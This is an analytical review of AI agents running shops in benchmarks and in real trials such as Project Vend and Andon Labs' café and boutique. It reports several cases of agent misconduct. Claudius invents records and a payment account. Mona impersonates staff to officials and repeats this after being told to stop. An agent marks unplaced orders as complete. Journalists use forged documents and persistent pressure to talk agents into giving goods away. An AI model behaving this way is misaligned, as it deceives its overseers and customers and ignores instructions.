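GPT-5.6 Sol responded well to smaller losses. It tried three small advertising campaigns, saw that all three were losing money, stopped two and cut the third to $2 a day. The third then made a profit of $152. At the published rate of return, that profit came from only about $17 of advertising, so it may reflect a single order. GLM 5.2 also saw that advertising one of its routes was losing money, but it kept stopping and restarting the campaign and never fixed the problem.

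DeepSeek V4 Pro showed the clearest failure to act. After a warning that it was trading without a permit, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to get the missing certificate, but it never used the tools to check the requirements or apply. It broke the rules 34 times in that run and paid $80,000 in fines, as much as its starting capital. A fine is a much clearer signal than a fall in sales because its cause is stated, it arrives soon after the mistake and it grows with each repetition. Better market data probably won't help an agent that ignores such a signal.

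Pan and colleagues picked these cases from 150 runs to illustrate differences between models. They don't report how often Gemini 3.5 Flash responds to a tariff or how often GPT-5.5 runs out of cash and fails to recover.

### What adaptation is worth in this market

Pan and colleagues also tested how much each skill is worth, using fixed programs instead of language models. They ran programs that differ in one part of the business, such as pricing, in matched markets. These tests show how much an agent could gain by learning, but not whether any model learns.

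| Skill | With the skill | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing products by demand, costs and sales | $144,069 | $80,433 (buys only the cheapest products) | $63,600 |
| Pricing by full costs, competition and sales | $144,069 | $93,806 (fixed high markup) | $50,300 |
| Choosing routes with tariffs in mind | $99,899 | about $74,000 (doesn't choose routes) | $25,900 |
| Acting on reports of events | $109,183 | $91,883 (ignores them) | $17,300 |
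| Checking those reports before acting | $115,791 | $109,183 (acts on all of them) | $6,600 |
| Responding to unexpected disruptions | $106,693 | $103,106 (ignores them) | $3,600 |
| Favoring suppliers it already has a relationship with | $104,904 | $105,382 (no preferences) | −$500 |

The largest gain, from choosing products well, comes mostly from research at the start. Public market information, which an agent can use before it sells anything, ranks the opportunities almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.972 with the hidden truth) and identifies the best country for a product category 93.3% of the time. The better program also adjusted later orders to what had sold, so some of the $63,600 came from learning. Separating that part from the effect of research would have required a third program that did the same research but ignored its sales.

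With pricing, too, an agent can work out its costs on the first day, but it can only learn from its sales that its markup is too high. The program with the fixed high markup kept 68% of its revenue after costs but averaged only 48 orders. An agent also benefits from researching tariffs at the start and checking them again whenever the rates change.

An agent can gain from event reports only during the run, because it can't look up an event before there is any sign of it. A program that checked the reports earned about $23,900 more than one that ignored them, and nearly three quarters of this gain came from responding to the reports at all, rather than from checking them. A program that believed every report put 35% of its event money into a false rumor and still did much better than the one that ignored the news. But using the reports well is closer to reading the news carefully than to learning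 from experience, because the same rule, to check a report before spending money on it, works throughout the run.

Disruptions to products, suppliers and routes are the purest test of reacting to change. The program that responded to them earned only 3.5% more than the one that ignored them, though it did better in eight of ten markets. A program that acted on misleading signals finished with $74,264, almost $29,000 less than if it had done nothing. An agent that isn't sure which signals to trust could reasonably leave its strategy unchanged.

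Loyalty to suppliers earned nothing, and chasing their discounts cost about $17,000. In E-Commerce Bench, by contrast, remembering what a supplier accepted last time is valuable all year. Business Arena has only 30 days of trading, so an agent can place few repeat orders and has little time to profit from what it learns about a supplier.

The advertising test is less convincing. A program that ran small trials gained $21.45 for every dollar it spent on advertising, while one that spent blindly gained only $4.94. Pan and colleagues count this in favor of careful testing. But the blind program spent almost six times as much, so by these figures it gained about a third more in total, which would make it the better choice for a shop with cash to spare.

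Pan and colleagues publish no learning curve for any model, so their results don't show whether agents choose products or set prices better on day 25 than on day 5. They could probably calculate one from their existing data. A good first measure would be the share of each day's orders sold below landed cost, because an agent can avoid such sales whether demand is high or low. If MiniMax M2.5 were still selling around two thirds of its orders below landed cost in the last week, it would have learned almost nothing from a month of losses.

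## Project Vend: a real shop whose customers kept telling the agent what was wrong

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran Project Vend in its offices with Andon Labs in 2025. The customers were its employees, who could write to the agent whenever they liked. Some explained the agent's mistakes in plain words, whereas an agent in the simulations mostly has to work them out from its sales and costs. The trial is therefore a good test of whether an agent uses signals that are hard to misread.

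### A fridge, a tablet and a chat channel

Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers the first phase, which ran from March 13 to April 17, 2025, according to the business magazine Inc. The shop was a small fridge in the company's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran it. The model was told that it owned the machine, had to make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

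Claudius could search the web, set prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Its e-mails went only to Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also played the wholesalers. Claudius could keep notes, because the shop's full history would not have fit in its context window.

TIME reported that the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800. One bad purchase could cause a loss of that size, so the drop is weak evidence about whether the agent learned. The individual episodes are better evidence, though Anthropic chose which ones to describe and doesn't report how often each kind of mistake happened. The customers were also unusual, because many of them tried to get the agent to misbehave for fun.

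### The discount that came back

Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25% off. One employee asked whether this made sense when "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees".

If 99% of sales are at 25% off, the average price is 75.25% of the list price, so the discount is in effect a price cut of about a quarter for everyone. A product that costs the shop $2 then needs a list price of about $2.67 to break even. Claudius could have kept the discount and raised its list prices by a third, or dropped the discount.

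It replied, "You make an excellent point!" After more discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and get rid of discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

The customer noticed the problem for Claudius, which is the first of the four steps from a signal to a changed price. Claudius then understood the problem well enough to propose a sensible fix. The later failure may have been one of memory, if the plan dropped out of the context window and Claudius didn't look it up in its notes. Claudius may also have still had the plan in its context and given in to the next person who asked.

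Anthropic offers some support for both explanations. It calls learning and memory "substantial challenges" in this phase, and it suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made the agent far too willing to grant requests. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project, told TIME that Claudius often gave discounts after appeals to fairness, such as a complaint that a colleague had got a code and the customer hadn't. Each discount therefore gave the next customer an argument for another one, and criticism of the discount policy would have had to outweigh a steady stream of such requests.

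The notes and context from the day the discounts returned would help decide between the two explanations. If they included the plan, forgetting wasn't the reason. Agents in the simulations have failed without forgetting. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly quoted the price it had paid before and then agreed to pay more. Whatever the cause, a correction that lapses within days is also a concern for anyone who hopes to keep an agent safe by telling it what to stop doing.

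Bad memory also made Claudius easy to cheat. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, describes an employee who tricked Claudius out of $200 by saying it had promised a discount earlier. An agent that can't check its past promises has to either take the customer's word or risk breaking a real promise. Other employees made up discount codes, and one got 100% off, according to Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker article about Anthropic, *What Is Claude?*. A checkout that rejected unknown codes would have prevented that, even if the agent learned nothing.

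### A $3 drink beside a free one

Claudius sold Coke Zero for $3 a can next to an employee fridge that had the same drink for free. A customer pointed this out, but Claudius carried on as before.

This is close to the simplest competitive problem a shop can have. In Vending-Bench Arena, an agent may have to guess from falling sales that a rival has cut its price. Here, the rival's price was zero and unlikely to change, and somebody had explained the problem to the agent. It should probably have stopped stocking Coke Zero and used the space for something else, since hardly anyone would pay even the wholesale price while the free fridge was full. The mistake is hard to excuse, though it can't have lost the shop much money, because there was only room for a few cans.

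Claudius also failed to take up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells online in the United States for $15. It replied that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions. Before shipping and labor, the sale would have earned $85, well over a third of what the shop lost during the whole phase.

The theory that Claudius failed because it was too eager to please fits the discounts well, but these two episodes are a problem for it. Nobody would have minded if Claudius had stopped selling Coke Zero, and accepting the $100 would have made a customer happy. In both cases, Claudius seems to have treated a message about its business as conversation that called for only a polite reply.

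### Busy with sales, careless about prices

Claudius watched its stock and reordered products that were running low, so it used its sales data to decide how much to buy. But it rarely used that data to set prices. Anthropic found only one case in which Claudius raised a price because of high demand, when Sumo Citrus, a kind of mandarin, went from $2.50 to $2.95.

The price increase was a reasonable experiment. If each fruit cost the shop $1.50, for example, the increase raised its profit per fruit from $1.00 to $1.45, so the shop would come out ahead if it kept at least 69% of its sales. We don't know whether it did, so the increase can't be counted as adaptation, which requires that results improve. The shop also ran only one such test in five weeks, even though it started with little idea of what its customers would pay.

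The metal cubes were a much more expensive failure. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Others joined in, and Claudius ordered about 40 cubes, according to TIME. It quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost and sold most of them at a loss. Lewis-Kraus reports that on one day in April, cube sales reduced the shop's net worth by 17%. If the shop was worth about $900 that morning, it lost about $150 that day, most of the loss for the whole phase.

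An agent that was learning its costs should make its worst pricing mistakes early, but any day in April falls in the second half of this phase. The shop had also had an earlier warning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* reports that the shop's net worth fell after it bought the cubes, partly recovered, and then dropped sharply as Claudius tried to boost sales.

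Claudius was right that its customers wanted cubes. But it sold them below cost, and those sales were a misleading guide to how many to order, because a price that low attracts buyers who would never pay enough for the shop to make money. To learn anything useful from the sales, Claudius had to compare the prices it charged with what it had paid. Its tools may not have made this easy, since Anthropic later changed them to always show the purchase cost.

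### What Claudius did pick up from its customers

Anthropic credits Claudius with adapting to its customers in some ways. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, Claudius quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. This helped the business, but it isn't much evidence of learning, because a model that can search the web could do the same on its first day.

The metal cubes are better evidence that Claudius could change its strategy. It turned one joke into a product line it called "specialty metal items". The change did respond to customers, but it lost money, so it doesn't fit the definition of adaptation either.

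The best candidate is a pre-order service. After an employee suggested taking advance orders for specialized goods, Claudius announced a "Custom Concierge" service on Slack. Advance orders suit a small shop because they show that someone wants a product before the shop pays for it. Anthropic doesn't report what the service earned.

Claudius seems to have been better at taking advice when it meant offering customers more. It launched the concierge service and the metal items, but soon reversed its decision to end the discounts. With so few cases, this may be a coincidence. If the pattern is real, it would make a shop look responsive while its profits got worse, because nearly everything it learned from customers would be new ways to spend money on them.

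Claudius's written records weren't always reliable. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. On March 31, it invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and the next day it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Its notes then described a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place, in which it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After telling employees this, it went back to normal.

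An agent that writes down events that didn't happen can also write down a sale, a promise or a supplier's price that never existed, and it would later have no reason to doubt the note. This is a risk of relying on better note-taking, which is often suggested as the solution to an agent's limited memory, although in this case the false note may have helped the agent recover.

### Phase two: new models, more tools and a manager

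The follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), came out in December and describes a much more successful business. By then, it had a second machine in San Francisco and shops in New York and London. Anthropic and Andon Labs had changed almost everything about how the agent worked:

| What people changed | The problem it addressed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, and later 4.5, replaced Sonnet 3.7 | Possibly all of them |
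| A database of customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders | Losing track of dealings with customers |
| The purchase cost of every item always visible | Selling below cost |
| A web browser for checking prices and delivery times | Quoting prices without research |
| Links for collecting payment before ordering | Customers who didn't pay what the goods had cost |
| Required checks before answering a product request | Low prices and unrealistic delivery times |
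| A second agent as manager | Discounts and free items |
| A third agent for custom merchandise | One agent doing every job |

Claudius still couldn't pay for anything itself, so a person checked each purchase.

Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the second phase went on. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, citing Anthropic's charts, reports that the business had heavy losses in April and May and made a profit every week from October. Stress balls with Anthropic's logo, one of the most popular products, had a margin of more than 40%.

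In a message that shows the scale of the shop, the manager agent congratulated Claudius on revenue of $408.75 in one day, about twice the target, and reported $2,649.20 so far towards a quarterly target of $15,000. It put the remaining gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low, an error that suggests these agents are unreliable at bookkeeping.

Some of the old problems remained. Hats with the shop's name on them sold at a loss of about 50%, according to The Decoder. A business might do this as advertising, but Anthropic isn't sure why it happened.

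Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, is much more positive. He says in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that after six months the machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that a year after it opened, people probably couldn't do much better. But no person ran the same shop for comparison, and Petersson's company is in the business of building such agents. One of its later agents, which bought supplies for a conference, recorded orders as complete when it hadn't placed them.

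### Why the shop began to make money

Anthropic considers the required procedures one of the most effective changes. In the first phase, when a customer asked for a new product, Claudius tended to answer immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its instructions required it to check both with its research tools first. Prices went up and delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic. In a message that Graham showed to CBS News, one employee complained about paying $15 for 120 grams of Swedish Fish candy.

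Anthropic compares these procedures to a company's institutional memory, where checklists stop employees from repeating common mistakes. The comparison fits because people, not the agent, did the learning. They noticed that Claudius quoted prices too low, worked out why, and wrote a rule into its instructions, where it would stay in the context window. Claudius did only one of the four steps, which was to act.

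An agent can follow a rule that it would probably not have developed and kept to on its own. This is encouraging, because an owner who knows what is going wrong may be able to fix it without retraining the model. But problems get harder for the owner to spot as the agent takes on more of the business, and a person will still have to notice if customers' tastes change.

The manager agent, Seymour Cash, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions, but it contributed less than one might expect. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. On their own, the drops in discounts and free items would look like the correction from phase one finally taking effect.

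That could easily have cost more than it saved. Suppose the shop used to give ten $2.50 discounts and two $10 refunds a week, for a total of $45. With 80% fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, it would give two discounts and six refunds, for a total of $65. The real numbers may have been more favorable, but only a total that includes refunds and credits could show that the shop had become less generous.

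Seymour Cash also approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money in spite of the manager. One likely reason the manager didn't help is that both agents used the same underlying model and so had many of the same weaknesses. A second agent's checks are much less useful if both agents tend to give in to customers. The two agents also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", until people changed their instructions.

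Anthropic was happier with Clothius, the merchandise agent, partly because it left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drinks. Even tungsten cubes became profitable in some versions, which was the most visible reversal of a phase-one failure. Humans were partly responsible, because making a profit got much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser engraver and could put logos on the cubes in-house.

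The market also became easier. Anthropic reports that its employees got tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Even an agent that behaved as before would have lost less money to discounts, because fewer people asked for them. Agent A, in the example of two hypothetical shops, gained from an easier market in the same way.

With so many changes, the improvement between the phases can't show that any agent learned its market during a deployment. Anthropic points out that there was no clean line between the phases and that it kept changing the system throughout. The results do suggest that this small shop, run by AI agents, could be made to work with enough help from people.

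Testing for learning in these data would require finding a few weeks when the model, tools and instructions all stayed the same, and checking whether the agent's decisions improved. The share of orders sold below cost would be a good measure, both here and in Business Arena.

Phase two has one clear case of agents accepting a correction. An employee proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both Claudius and Seymour Cash were enthusiastic. Another employee then told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans such contracts, and Seymour Cash canceled the deal. This was the right response, but the agents only had to remember the law for a few minutes and apply it to a single decision. Testing whether they had learned anything would require an employee to propose a similar contract a few weeks later.

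### The newsroom that got everything for free

Claudius took too little notice of good advice in Anthropic's office but far too much notice of bad advice in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. The newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a three-week trial that started in mid-November with a balance of $1,000. The journalists were customers, but Anthropic also wanted them to look for weaknesses.

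The first version again used Claude Sonnet 3.7. It was strict while only a few people could write to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat channel. After one argued with it over more than 140 messages, it announced a period in which everything would be free. Another cited a company rule that didn't exist, and the agent cut all its prices to zero. It also bought expensive items and gave them away, and was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

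The second version used Sonnet 4.5 and had Seymour Cash as its manager. At first, it ended the giveaway and turned down requests for lower prices. Then a journalist produced forged documents in which a board of directors suspended the manager's authority and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius told its manager that this looked like fraud, and the manager agreed. After more discussion, they accepted the documents anyway and made everything free again.

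These agents changed their whole pricing strategy because of what customers told them, and it ruined the business. Simply training an agent to give more weight to customers' messages might have got the Coke Zero out of the fridge in San Francisco, but it would have made the newsroom shop go broke faster.

The two failures may have the same cause. If an agent mainly responds to whoever is writing to it now, it will stop following good advice it hears only once and give in to a demand repeated 140 times. A good shopkeeper would also consider what each person stands to gain. The journalists were asking for free goods, while the employee who questioned the staff discount was arguing for higher prices for themselves and their colleagues, which is a good reason to take the argument seriously.

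Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have failed because it lost track of its goals as its context window filled with conversation. This explanation is plausible for the first version, which gave in after a very long argument. It is less convincing for the forged documents, because the agents had recognized the problem and then talked themselves out of it. The Wall Street Journal notes that the model had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude, so the trial may exaggerate how easily an ordinary customer could manipulate the agent.

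The manager told Claudius to get one of four named people to confirm that the board meeting had taken place, and to reject the documents otherwise. If the agents had followed that rule, the forgery would probably have failed.

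## Andon Market and the Stockholm café: agents that forgot their own orders and rules

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two businesses to the public, a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, and put an AI agent in charge of each. Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store* quotes a launch post in which the company wrote that vending machines had become "too easy" for the best models. In Project Vend, the earlier office shop, customers kept telling the agent what was wrong. Passers-by who dislike a shop usually walk on without saying why, so these two agents had to rely more on their sales figures and their staff.

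Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, manages the boutique, Andon Market. The café's agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini until Andon Labs switched models. Andon Labs formally employs the staff at both businesses, so their pay doesn't depend on an agent's judgment alone.

### Too many gloves and too little bread

Mona started with a lease, about $21,000 and a short brief to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details. It was good at setting up the business. It drew up a list of tasks from the lease, arranged electricity and internet, advertised for baristas and hired two. But the police sent back its application for an outdoor seating permit, which included a sketch of the street, though Mona had never seen it.

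Mona's daily ordering was much worse. By mid-May, it had bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Some days it ordered too much bread, and other days it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

Mona's repeated orders suggest forgetting more strongly than the stock of 3,000 gloves, which would last two baristas 75 days if each used 20 a day. Qahwa World's *The café run by AI just ordered 3,000 pairs of gloves* quotes one barista as saying that gloves arrived "about once a day". PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona also placed ten separate orders with a supplier of disposables within 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees.

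Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, blames the context window. She told the Associated Press that once an old order drops out of it, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past".

This explains the gloves well, because an agent that can't remember ordering gloves and can't see the shelf has a reason to buy some. But Mona dealt with its suppliers by e-mail, so it could probably have found the old orders by searching its messages. Andon Labs could easily test whether forgetting caused the glove orders by showing Mona its last month of orders every time it places a new one. If Mona kept ordering gloves, forgetting would not be the cause.

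A larger context window wouldn't have helped with Mona's order of canned tomatoes, or with the 120 eggs it ordered for a kitchen without a stove. Fresh tomatoes for the sandwiches were spoiling too quickly, and Mona tried to solve the problem by ordering 22.5 kg of canned ones, according to the Andon Labs post that Willison (2026) quotes. Mona had noticed a real problem in its stock, but the change was useless because canned tomatoes don't suit fresh sandwiches.

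The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. The Tico Times (2026) reports that the display included ten liters of olive oil and nine of coconut milk, neither of which was needed for the menu Mona had designed.

### What Mona changed, and who asked for it

The clearest changes in the café began when somebody told Mona about a problem. The table combines episodes from Andon Labs' post, as PYMNTS reports it, with a June visit described in Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026).

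| What someone told Mona | Who | What Mona did |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwiches made in advance went bad before anyone bought them | A barista | Agreed to stop having them made in advance |
| The café needed a proper sandwich fridge | The same barista | Checked the price and bought a cheaper cold plate |
| The kitchen couldn't cook eggs | Staff | Suggested the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded |
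| It must stop writing to officials under an employee's name | Andon Labs | Did it again under another employee's name |

Making sandwiches to order is the best candidate for adaptation. Unsold food is a market signal, and the change should reduce waste, although no figures confirm that it did. However, it was the barista who noticed the unsold sandwiches. Mona could have found the problem by comparing the number of sandwiches the staff made with the number they sold.

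The impersonation is more worrying. Mona had written to the alcohol licensing department posing as an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human name faster. It may have forgotten the instruction to stop, or it may have thought the instruction covered only that one employee, in which case better memory would not have prevented the repeat.

By June, Andon Labs had switched Mona from Gemini to GPT-5.5, which caused the largest change in the agent's behavior. Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista who worked under both versions, said the old Mona was relaxed and open to ideas. The new one checked stock down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them some.

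These are good questions for a manager who wants to learn what customers will buy. But when Nextgov/FCW's columnist asked for a cinnamon bun, Mona hadn't ordered any, and most of the rest of the menu was unavailable too. Mona had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff. GPT-5.5 apparently paid more attention to its market than Gemini had, but it still forgot things. We can't tell how much of the difference came from the model, because this was a single café that changed models once, and Mona had also been trading for longer by then.

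### Booming or going bankrupt?

In the same week of May, PYMNTS and Landymore drew opposite conclusions about the café from similar facts. PYMNTS said in its headline that business had boomed, and reported revenue of 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in the first two weeks. Landymore wrote that Gemini was driving the café out of business, because the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000.

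Both verdicts were premature. More than a quarter of the early revenue may have come from two enterprising but unusual deals, which can't sustain a café. One customer paid $952 for 300 free-coffee codes to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months.

Most of the money went on one-time set-up costs, according to Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026), so Landymore overstates the role of needless supplies in the loss of three quarters of the budget. Mona's first task list included a $13,000 deposit, which would account for most of the spending by itself if it came out of the same budget.

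Later figures are much worse for Mona. In June, a screen in the café showed that 18,486 kronor remained of the original 300,000. That starting sum is about $28,000, not $21,000, so Andon Labs may have added money. The café lost 715 kronor before lunch on the day of the visit. If it lost that much every day, the remaining money would have lasted less than four weeks.

Yet the café was still open in November. Unless its results improved sharply, Andon Labs must have covered its losses. This makes the café a more forgiving test than Vending-Bench, where a run ends if the agent goes too long without being able to pay its fee.

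An improvement looks unlikely. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café now logs fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in. In its first weeks, the café had 50 to 80 visitors a day. If each of them bought something, early revenue averaged roughly 40 to 60 kronor per visitor. Ten purchases at 60 kronor would bring in 600 kronor, about a fifth of the early daily average.

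The model's fees are a cost that a human manager wouldn't add, and they don't automatically fall when sales do. In May, Mona ran every 30 minutes to check its e-mail and make decisions. That schedule would mean 48 runs a day, about five for every purchase. If Andon Labs lets it change the schedule, one of the more useful things Mona could learn from its accounts is that a nearly empty café needs less managing.

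The fall in customers doesn't by itself show that Mona failed to learn. People may visit an AI's café only once, so customer numbers would probably have fallen under any manager. Nobody opened a similar café under a human manager for comparison, and many new cafés lose money. Mona's response to the decline would be better evidence. An agent that followed its sales would have ordered less, shortened the menu or tried to attract regulars. In June, Mona was still offering a menu that it couldn't supply, which was likely to drive away the few customers who came back.

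### A boutique full of candles

Luna had far more money. Andon Labs gave it $100,000, a company card and a three-year lease in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of San Francisco, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the concept, stock, prices and opening hours, hired two people and commissioned a mural. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The shop opened on April 10 and had not made a profit by mid-August.

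Luna stocked the shop with art prints, books, games, stationery and candles. A New York Times reporter found too many candles, empty front windows and no signs, according to Shop Association. Luna had also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. It may have been trying to get rid of a surplus, or it may have found the covers in its inventory and no longer known why it had bought them.

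The shop was still selling the candles in the spring, when its website advertised them as Mother's Day gifts from $34, beside a pair of olive oils for $85 (Andon Market, 2026). Luna may have been sensibly clearing excess stock, or it may have stuck to its first idea of what a boutique sells. We could tell which only from each product's sales over time.

Luna's stock did change in other ways. In *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post from its thirteenth day of trading, Luna described ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards and arranging to sell local art on consignment, all without human approval. Consignment means the shop pays the artist only after the work sells. This is useful when it isn't yet clear what customers want, because an unsold picture only takes up wall space.

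In the same post, Luna answered critics on the discussion site Hacker News. One had argued that the shop proved only that people find AI interesting. Luna agreed that curiosity wouldn't sustain a three-year lease and wrote that quality had to bring people back. It also claimed that revenue was growing. The post also advertises the shop, so it is weak evidence of how the business was doing. iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF* describes a visit around that time, with few customers in the shop and two employees who apparently had nothing to do.

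The local news site SFGATE visited the store in September. According to the headline of Slashdot's summary, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the store had no customers and nothing useful, and it was losing money fast. Luna had acknowledged the danger in April, with a critic's help, and by September it seems to have come true. Luna may have tried to prevent this and failed, since it's possible to know that a shop needs repeat customers without knowing how to get them.

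Luna can view still images from a security camera. After it saw an employee using a phone during a slow hour, it wrote stricter phone rules into the employee handbook, NBC News reported, according to Claw Times. This was one of its clearest reactions to something it saw in the shop, and it acted without being asked, showing more initiative than it did in some other matters. But the new rules did nothing about the bigger problem, a lack of customers.

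We should be careful about judging either agent from such stories. If Luna or Mona made sensible small adjustments, reporters would have had little reason to mention them. Andon Labs also benefits from attention, and an agent that buys 6,000 napkins gets more of it than one that raises the price of a notebook after a good week. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) goes further and sees no clear purpose for the boutique except as marketing for the company. That is too dismissive, since Andon Labs has published plenty of its agents' embarrassing mistakes.

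### The attendance policy that Luna forgot

In August, newspapers around the world reported that an AI had fired a human employee at Andon Market, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), the agent was much more hesitant in its logs than the news reports suggested.

Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It noticed the employee's lateness but only gave repeated warnings and arranged extra training. Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and asked whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna first suggested a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after further guidance, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and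 carried it out.

This episode is about lateness rather than the market, but it is unusually good evidence about memory because Luna found the policy once someone told it to look. The policy was already in storage, so more storage wouldn't have helped. Luna needed a reminder of the rule when the employee was late again. YC-Bench avoids this problem by showing the agent its notes on every turn, which is easy with a short list of clients and harder with everything a shop has ever written down.

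Forgetting may not fully explain the delay. In its April blog post, Luna said it wouldn't fire anyone lightly and would first work with an employee who was performing badly. The months of warnings and training roughly matched that promise. Lukas Petersson, the Andon Labs co-founder, thinks a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. Many people would consider Luna's patience a virtue, or at least a safer fault than firing too quickly.

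Luna may also not have reached the final recommendation entirely on its own. Andon Labs asked whether the person was "still a good fit" and gave more guidance when Luna's answer was a warning, which made it fairly clear what answer it expected. Andon Labs could have learned more by only asking Luna to reread its policy and then waiting to see what it did.

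## Why agents fail to use what the market tells them

In both the simulations and the real shops, agents often got useful evidence about their market and kept their old strategy. The signals and the ways of measuring adaptation differed a lot:

| Case | Main signals | How soon they arrived | How adaptation was measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | Sales, suppliers' quotes | Overnight | Final balance, excerpts of reasoning | Some better deals with suppliers, no documented price change that paid off |
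| Vending-Bench Arena | Sales lost to rivals | By the next morning | Balances, excerpts of reasoning | Cartels and undercutting, probably from habit |
| E-Commerce Bench | Prices paid before, returned goods | At once for prices, days for returns | Prices on repeat orders | 15 of 18 models did worse than chance |
| YC-Bench | Jobs that grew, missed deadlines | At once for the growth, a week or more for deadlines | Share of jobs from bad clients, notes | Three models learned whom to refuse |
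| Business Arena | Tariffs, fines, unsold stock | At once to several weeks | Records of single decisions | A few clear successes, many losses |
| Project Vend | Customers' explanations | Within minutes | Reported episodes | Good advice accepted, then dropped |
| Stockholm café | Waste, staff complaints, falling sales | The same day to several weeks | Reported episodes | Changes when someone asked, repeated orders |
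| Andon Market | Sales, empty shop, late employee | The same day to several months | Reported episodes | Some new stock, a forgotten staff policy |

An agent may fail to use what the market tells it because it lost the evidence, never looked it up, or had it and didn't act on it. Slow feedback can't be the main problem. Claudius was told within minutes that it was giving nearly all its customers a discount, and DeepSeek V4 Pro received a fine soon after each violation, but neither fixed its mistake for good.

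### Evidence that dropped out of the context window

Forgetting best fits the Stockholm café, where Mona kept ordering gloves. It could also explain why Claudius brought back its discounts, though giving in to customers explains that just as well.

E-Commerce Bench allows a rough test, because some models lost much more of their history than others. If forgetting were the main cause of overpaying, those models should have the worst AnchorRatios, the measure on which a score above 1 means that repeat orders cost more than chance would predict. Fan and colleagues describe the losses of four models:

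| Model | History lost per run, in context windows | AnchorRatio |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.5 | 1.548 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 1.421 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 | 0.918 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 1.043 |

The two models that lost the most history, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, did best. GPT-5.5 may have made up for its losses with notes, since it used them about 135 times per run, more than any other model. But Gemini 3.5 Flash used its notes only 13 times. Four models are too few to prove much, especially since they differ in many other ways, but the pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if forgetting explained the failures.

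The results from YC-Bench also fit this explanation poorly. The harness shows agents their notes on every turn, and some agents still broke rules they had written there.

Most of these businesses also keep records outside the context window, such as Mona's e-mails, so an agent can often look up what it has forgotten. Forgetting therefore does lasting damage mainly when the agent doesn't check those records.

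### A supermarket run on too little information

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), first published in March, measures how often agents check market information. It simulates a supermarket for up to 180 days, using sales records from Dominick's, a former Chicago chain. The agent chooses suppliers, orders stock and sets prices. A cheap supplier saves money immediately, but poor-quality goods lead to returns and to bad reviews that reduce later sales. The hardest of the three original markets has 20 product categories, changing supplier prices and 20 news items a day.

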